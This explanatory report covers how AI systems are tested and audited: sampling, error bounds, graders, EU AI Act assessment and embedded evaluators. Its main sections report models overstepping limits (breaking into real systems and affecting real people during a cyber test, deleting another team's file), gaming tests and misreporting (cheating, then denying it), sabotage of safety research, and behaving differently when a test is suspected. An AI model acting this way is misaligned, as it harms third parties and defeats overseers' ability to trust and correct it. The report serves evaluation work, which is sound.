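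### Tasks for use and misuse

To test ordinary use, Martin can draw chats at random from the firm's logs and ask the chatbot the shoppers' questions again. Suppose discounted items come up in 10% of chats and the chatbot is wrong in a fifth of those, which produces the overall error rate of 2%. A random sample of 300 chats would contain about 30 on discounted items and about six wrong answers.

He could learn more about the weak spot by sampling 150 chats on discounted items and 150 on everything else. He would then find about 30 errors in the 300 chats, but reporting an error rate of 10% would be a mistake. He has to weight the two groups by how often they occur, which gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2%.

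Misuse is harder to sample, because attackers choose their inputs and adapt to what works. Testers look for weaknesses by deliberately attacking the system, which is called red teaming. Using the example of a banking chatbot, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* that attacks from outside a chatbot's field can produce a misleading success rate. They also describe a Chinese-language test set that exposed weaknesses English sets had missed. Martin would therefore write attacks specifically for a refund chatbot, in the languages its shoppers use. In one he might invent a promise from the shop's manager, and in another he might paste an email containing a hidden instruction to approve the refund.

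The result depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan, a security startup, pays people to attack AI models in public competitions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in these competitions. 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 people ever had a success. Some of the others may hardly have tried. Still, if Judith spent half an hour trying to trick the chatbot and failed, that would be weak evidence that a determined fraudster would fail too.

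### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the chatbot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, testers usually look for the p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers have long used it for treatments that have shown no side effects so far.

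| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Martin needs about 300 error-free trials to support the refund firm's limit of 1%. The bank's chatbot supplier needs about 3,000 because its limit is one misstated fee per thousand answers. Its 500 error-free answers support a limit of only 0.6%, which is six times as high.

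If failures occur, the test has to be larger. With one failure the upper bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n, so the bank's supplier would need about 4,700 or 6,300 trials to support the same limit. The supplier may well need a larger test, because even a good chatbot often fails one that allows no errors. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would answer 3,000 questions without an error only about 22% of the time.

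The supplier also has to fix the number of trials in advance. A chatbot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a supplier that kept repeating the test with new questions, without improving the chatbot, would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

Small tests can also miss failures that are not rare. In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access, as was its practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about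 a 31% chance of seeing no failures.

### Why real inputs break the formula

The rule of three applies only to independent trials. Suppose Martin reached 3,000 trials by asking 100 different questions 30 times each. If the chatbot always answers a given question the same way, he has only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Language models usually vary their answers somewhat, so the correct bound lies in between. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repetitions and ρ measures how similar the results for the same question are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 repetitions and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.5%. Martin would have to guess ρ, though, because a test without failures provides no data for estimating it.

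Answers to different questions can also go wrong together. If a shop changes its refund policy and nobody tells the firm, every answer about that shop's deadlines becomes wrong on the same day. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the success rate of attacks can vary from one session to the next, and suggest averaging over several sessions.

The formula also assumes that the test questions represent what the chatbot will face. Chats from March may contain few questions about Christmas gifts, and logs from existing clients may not show what customers of a new furniture seller will ask. More trials do not help, because even 30,000 correct answers are no evidence about discounted items if no question mentioned one. Besides statistics, an evaluator therefore has to know the business well enough to suspect which questions are missing.

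### Grading the outputs

Somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. People are slow and disagree about borderline cases, so evaluators often use a second AI model as the grader, but that model also makes mistakes. If the grader catches 80% of wrong answers, a test of 300 questions with no flagged errors supports an upper bound of 1.25% on the error rate (3 ÷ (0.8 × 300)), and Martin needs 375 questions to lower the bound to 1%. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of correct answers would report about three errors in 300 even if the chatbot made none. To check the grader, Martin can give it 100 answers he knows are wrong and count how many it catches. A person can then review everything it flags in the real test.

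Grading is harder still when the system carries out a task instead of answering a question, because a correct result can come from cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and reviewed all 1,518 runs individually. When the instructions did not prohibit cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, so the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating.

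Earlier reviews found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs on such tasks. Those reviews probably covered other models, so the stricter grading may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated these models by more than half.

Auditors cannot rely on asking a model whether it misbehaved. AISI tested five models for cheating on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

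### Testing again after each change

A small change can make a system behave better or worse. When Kouremetis strengthened the warnings against cheating, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with a warning than without one. Similarly, if the refund firm added the instruction "always follow the shop's current policy", the chatbot might start refusing to answer whenever it couldn't find the policy. Tools matter as much as instructions. In AISI's incident, the model could reach real people only because it had internet access.

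Martin should therefore leave the firm with a test it can run before every release. If a grader has already proved reliable, running 300 questions every two weeks takes little effort. But engineers who see the same questions every time will start fixing just those answers, so some of the questions should be new or hidden from them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in developers' training data.

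### Rates of cheating from under 1% to over 60%

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, gives a good idea of what behavioral results look like. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as running programs and changing files.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and runs each variant of a scenario five times. It counts cases where the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

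The tracker's own figures and those in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), include:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
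| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, and chance cannot explain a difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. But a slightly different choice of scenarios could easily reverse the order of the top two models, which scored 0.8% and 1.1%, because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%.

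Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer learns little from the supplier's name. If the refund firm switched to a cheaper model from the same supplier, its chatbot might behave quite differently even though its contract and risk assessment barely changed. The rates also apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios, and everyday work may offer fewer or different opportunities to cheat. The firm would have to build its own scenario to find out whether a complaints agent would close complaints without solving them.

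### When a model suspects a test

Martin's refund questions look like a shopper's. A scenario that tempts an agent to misbehave is harder to disguise, and the agent may notice that it is being tested. This ability to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness, and the worry is that a model that has it may behave well in the test and differently afterward. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness that a model voices in its answer or written reasoning from awareness that is visible only in its internal workings.

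AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model reliably pursues the goals that people intend it to.

In AISI's published tests of this kind, the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used this setting in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* to test whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research. AISI explains that a model could do so by weakening safety guardrails or adding subtle bugs to the tools people use for oversight.

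In a later round, AISI ran the models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make the setting more realistic. No model began to sabotage the research unprompted. AISI also gave the models tasks in which earlier actions had already started to undermine the research, and checked whether they would continue. Claude Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.7 in none. The test that produced the 96% figure probably had a similar design and used the model's written reasoning as evidence of what it had considered.

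The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility, though it may not have been convinced or acted any differently. But AISI's scenarios are apparently easy to recognize, since all the models in the later round could reliably tell them from records of real use when AISI asked them to. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网.

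Nobody seems to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes the results. Anthropic scored transcripts of its own automated tests of Mythos 5.2 and found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how large the effect was or whether it made the model's behavior look better or worse.

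A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse as a result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Believing it was in a test seems to have made the model more dangerous in these runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behavior from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence.

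### What different kinds of access allow

An evaluator's options depend on what the developer is willing to share.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measure how the system responds to chosen inputs and estimate failure rates | Why it fails, and failures that only unusual inputs trigger |
| Model internals | Look for signs of unvoiced suspicion or deception, and alter them to see whether behavior changes | What many of the internal signals mean |
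| Training data | Check whether the model has already seen the test questions, and look for the origin of a fault | How the model will behave in a new situation |
| Process records | See how the system behaved in real use or earlier tests, and which version was running | Anything that nobody recorded or that a search fails to find |

Queries are enough for most of Martin's work on refunds, but they can't establish whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic measured this unstated awareness inside Claude Mythos Preview and also tried suppressing it. If a model behaves worse when its developer suppresses this awareness, its good behavior in the test probably depended on recognizing the test.

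Training data may not reveal why a model misbehaves. In an incident separate from AISI's, Mythos 5 gained unauthorized access to an outside party's computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic searched the model's training process for the source of some of its biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause.

Records can reveal events that no test anticipated, if someone searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents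 and no others of similar or greater severity. Few organizations could repeat this, but the refund firm could, on a small scale, have a model compare every recorded chat with the shops' policies.

Martin can ask the firm for its chats and release records. He would have to ask the supplier of the rented language model for the model's internals and training data, and a company with 20 employees has little power to insist.

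### Martin's skills and Judith's

Evaluators' and auditors' work overlaps more than the two résumés suggest. Both have to make vague claims precise, keep track of versions, draw samples and record evidence so that someone else can check it. Judith may well be better than Martin at some of this. But she can qualify as a certification auditor without being able to weight a sample, calculate an upper bound, check a grader or write an attack.

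She also wouldn't know how to contain a dangerous test. When an agent can send messages or spend money, the test itself can do harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests in real time and reassessed the tests' design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the refund chatbot can issue refunds, Martin needs a copy of a shop with invented orders, so that no test moves real money.

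Judith doesn't need all these skills, because an auditor does not have to run the test. She does need to be able to question the person who ran it:

- Which version did you test, and what has changed since?
- How did you choose the questions, and what did you leave out?
- How many of the trials were really different from one another?
- How many wrong answers does your grader miss?
- How high could the failure rate be, given your result?

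An auditor could probably learn within a few days to ask these questions and to notice when the client has no answer. Recognizing a plausible but wrong answer takes more experience. For example, if the firm says it drew its questions at random from the logs, Judith has to think to ask whether the logs include chats that shoppers abandoned.

### The specialists are uncertain too

Better training for auditors would not remove all the uncertainty, because even the best-equipped evaluators are sometimes wrong about their own models. Anthropic has full access to its models' internals, training data and records. Yet after its models broke into real systems, it acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment this severe. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment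 from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had increased its uncertainty, not because of a new measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Judging how an AI system behaves may be getting harder. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts and expected people's ability to audit and monitor AI systems to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than expected. For example, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.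 The previous best was about six minutes. If a model can do more without writing out its reasoning, an evaluator who relies on that reasoning has less to read. The Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

Auditors are not fully equipped to judge how an AI system behaves, partly because they lack training and partly because the science is incomplete. A course in statistics and test design would help Judith recognize a test that is too small or leaves something out, but it could not teach her how to correct a result for a model behaving differently when it detects a test, because nobody has worked out how to do that.

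How much each part matters depends on the system. A refund chatbot that misreads a shop's policy has no apparent reason to hide the mistake from a tester, so established methods can measure most of what shoppers care about. For an agent that writes software or controls a company's accounts, even Martin might have to report that he found no sabotage but does not know how reliable that result is.

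## Which other kinds of assessment test the AI system itself?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can complete an audit without testing the client's AI system. Other assessors test AI systems themselves or can require someone else to. Some get this power from European law and others from the rules of a private scheme. Since 2026, a few AI developers have also let outside researchers work inside their companies.

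### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including requirements on training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider must show that its system meets them before putting it on the market. In some cases it needs a notified body, which is an organization that an EU state has designated to assess products under EU law. Article 43 of the Act determines who makes the assessment:

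| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces or emotions | A notified body, although the provider may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the official European standards |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | The provider |
| AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often a notified body |
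| Systems that are not high-risk, such as the refund chatbot | Nobody |

The Act therefore requires outside assessment in fewer cases than people might expect from its reputation. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants tests its own product and signs its own declaration.

The competence rules for notified bodies address the technology more directly than those in ISO/IEC 42006. Article 31 requires a notified body to have enough technical and scientific staff permanently available, with experience of the relevant types of AI system and of data. Judith's year near a fraud detector would be a weak qualification for assessing face recognition. The body must also be independent of the provider and its competitors, and it may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgment. Unlike a certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, it may subcontract part of the work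 if the provider agrees, so it could hire a testing laboratory. It remains responsible for the result and needs enough in-house expertise to evaluate the laboratory's work.

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. It can require more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If all other reasonable means fail, it can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters. After certification, it periodically audits the quality management system and can test the AI system again.

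No rule for ISO/IEC 42001 audits goes this far. But a notified body must test the system itself only if it is dissatisfied with the provider's tests. An assessor who does not notice that a provider tested its emotion recognizer almost entirely on young adults has no reason to run further tests.

The public learns little from these assessments. The provider pays the notified body, which must keep what it learns confidential. The body reports refused and withdrawn certificates to the authorities but does not publish its reasoning.

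There is also little experience to learn from yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A buyer can look up a notified body, and the kinds of product it may assess, in the European Commission's NANDO database.

### Where the European standards fit

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace this assessment. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) describes the standard as a foundation for the management systems that the Act requires, but says it omits some of the Act's specific requirements.

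The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC have therefore drafted a separate quality-management standard for the Act, prEN 18286. Both standards deal with how a company works, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organization set many of its own objectives, while prEN 18286 is designed around the provider's legal duties for each high-risk system. Once the Commission cites a finished standard of this kind in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

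Following prEN 18286, a quality-management standard, would still not allow the maker of an emotion recognizer to assess itself. Self-assessment depends on standards for the system's own properties, such as accuracy and robustness, which prEN 18286 does not cover.

Europe is also adopting ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors. According to DIN, the German standards institute, a draft of the German and European edition came out in August 2026. Adoption would make the rules a European standard, but the auditors would not become notified bodies as a result.

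### Product schemes with testable criteria

The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organization, is a long questionnaire about a single AI system. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first rates how much harm the system could do in each area, then collects evidence and uses it to argue that the system meets the criteria.

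In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied the catalogue to an art installation that uses a webcam to read a viewer's facial expression and changes a film's plot in response. In earlier papers, they could only list the installation's faults, because nobody maintained the emotion-recognition software any more. They then rebuilt the model so that they could correct the faults they found.

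The assessment soon showed that the training and testing data contained too little information on age, race and other characteristics to tell whether the model worked equally well for everyone. A review of policies could easily have missed this problem. The researchers switched to data that included this information. Further tests revealed inconsistent performance and gaps in the documentation and test procedures. The improved model was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

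This is good evidence that testable criteria can improve a system, but much weaker evidence that the system deserves a certificate, because the people who assessed the model had also built it. They examined only two of the six areas and, for lack of time, left out others with a similar risk. But they published the model and its documentation, so an outsider can repeat the tests, which most certificates don't allow. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the catalogue is useful preparation for the AI Act but cannot replace the missing European standards.

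AIUC-1, a private American standard for AI agents, addresses systems that change after a test. It combines a review of the company's safeguards with technical tests by outside parties, and the company must have those tests repeated at least every three months. This is far better than one visit a year, though the refund-chatbot firm, which releases a new version every two weeks, would still release six or seven versions between tests.

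The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents. Unlike an ordinary certifier, an insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to want difficult tests. But it also wants to sell policies, so the strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss it bears.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Questionnaires and quarterly tests give outsiders little insight into how a developer trains its most advanced models. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late. First, a model can do serious damage inside the company before its release. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, including whether the company monitors every use. Third, the model may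 recognize that it is being tested.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, cites an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose so early in development that a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo sells its services to AI companies and has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about timing does not depend on that interest.

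In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

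Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators are very different from the competence criteria for auditors. They include expertise in assessing advanced models and an understanding of how such assessments can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Evaluators should also own no shares in the company. Martin might well meet these criteria, but Judith would not.

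OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms vary:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, no payment, one public report |
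| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | Signals inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

The terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the announcements at length. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices but thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work for OpenAI.

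### What the evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the people Transluce sends.

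Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object most to the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Employees can tell an evaluator what to look for, as a shop assistant might tell Judith about complaints that never reached the refund firm. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

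The restrictions on publishing are at least as important. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and its protocols include disclosure periods that can delay a report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

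In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much redactions can remove. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, those companies had withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

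However, METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights, and Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A reader of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no such warning if the client withheld its chat logs.

### Are the embedded evaluators independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot be one because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time, and the two organizations are socially too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

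The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic wants it there. A notified body has more authority than METR, since a provider that needs its certificate cannot sell the system without it.

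The objection about closeness is easier to test against METR's published work. METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehavior was very low. But it found weak reasoning in several places, suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the results, and identified minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

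In November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but this time it thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. These are the kinds of disagreement one hopes to see from a competent reviewer. They do not prove that METR would publish a conclusion seriously damaging to Anthropic, because it has not yet reached one.

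METR is financially more independent than Judith's employer, which, like other certification bodies, depends on fees from the clients it audits. METR took no payment for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments.

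### Should somebody grade the audits or license the evaluators?

A company could call a six-week pilot, a quarterly test or a review of documents an "independent audit" in a press release. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between audits of the leading developers. The lowest level is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

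Audit levels would help buyers who cannot judge an audit's methods. They would also let a company choose a modest audit without presenting it as a thorough one. But someone with enough expertise would have to check that each audit deserves its level, and finding such assessors is already a problem.

Licensing would control who may evaluate AI systems. Pötsch suggested that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security could certify "Trusted AI Evaluators for High-Risk Systems", or add AI to the specialties, such as smartcards, that it already has for people who evaluate security products. Such a license would require skill in evaluating a type of product, whereas the existing ISO/IEC 42001 credentials mostly concern auditing.

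Bills in the US Congress differ on who should test AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy. The VET Artificial Intelligence Act would leave testing to companies and outside evaluators, with voluntary guidelines from the government's standards institute, NIST.

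A license only makes sense if people agree on what a competent evaluator does. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that they do, at least for the danger of people losing control of AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape control. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then see which evaluators are good, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

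This seems right for the most advanced models, though METR's redacted report shows how much a company can limit such scrutiny. It applies less to the refund chatbot, which can be tested with established methods, so an exam for people who test such systems is feasible now. The exam could require candidates to find the flaws in a test report, and Judith could take it too.

### How could certification use this work?

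A certification body can use a laboratory's test results without becoming a laboratory itself. The refund firm could pay an independent laboratory to test its chatbot, then show the report to Judith, who could use it as evidence like any other record. Accreditation bodies already accredit laboratories for particular tests under another standard, ISO/IEC 17025. The ban on outsourcing would not apply, because the firm would hire the laboratory and the certification body would still do the whole audit.

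Suppose the laboratory asks 3,000 independent questions that represent the shoppers' chats, and finds ten wrong answers. That is an error rate of about 0.3%, comfortably below the firm's limit of 1%. Judith does not need to repeat the calculation. She would check that:

- the laboratory's accreditation covers this kind of test;
- the report names the version of the chatbot and its instructions;
- the questions match how shoppers use the chatbot, including questions on discounted items;
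- the firm tested again after later changes;
- someone at the firm acted on the ten wrong answers.

Much of this is ordinary audit work, but the third check is the difficult one because a laboratory can carry out a test perfectly and still ask the wrong questions. A sector scheme could solve part of this problem in advance by specifying how laboratories must choose their questions. Accreditation for testing chatbots would also require a method that an accreditation body can assess, so it would probably come first for narrow tasks such as refund advice.

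The ban on advising clients still allows Judith to record that the firm's test falls short of a requirement and to explain what the requirement means. Her employer could also publish general conditions that apply to every client, for example that it accepts laboratory reports only if they state the version, the sampling method and the uncertainty. She may not choose the firm's error limit or send the firm to her employer's sister company for a solution, because she or a colleague would later be judging work that she or the sister company had designed.

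For the rented language model, the firm could add a published assessment by a group such as METR or Apollo. The assessment might show that the model tends to hide its mistakes, which would be a reason to monitor the chatbot more closely. It would not show whether the chatbot gives correct refund advice, because that depends on the firm's instructions and the shops' policies.

Certification bodies could also disclose what their auditors were not allowed to see, as the evaluators do. For example, a certificate could state that the auditors asked for chat logs and received only monthly summaries. Adding that line would take almost no effort. Buyers would learn more from it than from another page of policies, and clients would have a reason to share the logs.

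### What it would cost, and who would do it

Bot Mutiny reports that the METR team at Anthropic held about 15 interviews and was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks. That is roughly 140 person-days, almost 15 times the 9.5 auditor days for the refund firm. If each of the 9,700 possible certificate holders estimated earlier had an assessment of this size every year, the work would occupy about 6,000 full-time specialists, not counting the clients' engineers.

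Checking whether a chatbot gets refund deadlines right doesn't take 140 days, which is a reason to match the depth of an assessment to the system. A handful of companies train the most advanced models, and thousands of others pay to use them. One thorough assessment of a model can therefore inform the audits of all the firms that use it, provided the developer lets the evaluators publish enough detail.

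Laboratories can also save specialists' time by using one test design for many clients. Suppose a test of refund chatbots takes ten specialist days to design and one more to adapt and run for each client. Testing twenty clients' chatbots would take 30 specialist days with a shared design, compared with 220 if each client commissioned its own. The laboratory would still have to replace some questions regularly, because a widely used test soon becomes known.

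Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said, according to EconoTimes. The same few groups already appear on several lists of evaluators. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hugging Face was in early talks to become another of Anthropic's evaluators. If certification bodies have to compete with notified bodies and AI developers for these few specialists, certification will depend on tests that a specialist can design once and less specialized staff can run many times.

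## What happened when earlier certifiers lacked the expertise?

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are too new to have much of a record, but private auditors have judged carbon projects, medical devices, factories and internet security for longer. In each field, some certificates proved much less reliable than people had assumed, and officials or courts investigated why.

Lack of expertise is only one possible reason an auditor might miss a problem. The auditor's task may have been too narrow, the auditor may have been lenient with a paying client, or the client may have hidden the truth. One way to check whether expertise was the cause is to ask whether a better-trained auditor with the same task, fee and access would have found the problem.

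### Carbon-offset validators

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was a United Nations scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A project in a developing country, such as a wind farm that replaced coal power, earned credits for the emissions it avoided, and richer countries could count those credits toward their emissions targets. Private companies called validators checked each project before the scheme's Executive Board registered it, and later verified the reductions. Several, including DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD, also certified management systems.

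Validating a project required technical judgment. A project deserved credits only if it was "additional", meaning it would not have gone ahead without them. To assess a wind farm's claim, a validator had to know roughly what turbines cost and whether investors in that country were building them anyway.

By June 2007, the Board had ordered spot checks of three validators, and all three had failed on several grounds, according to the Taipei Times (2007). The Board's chairman said the issue was competence and "the ability of the company to do a proper job", but the Board suspended none of the validators.

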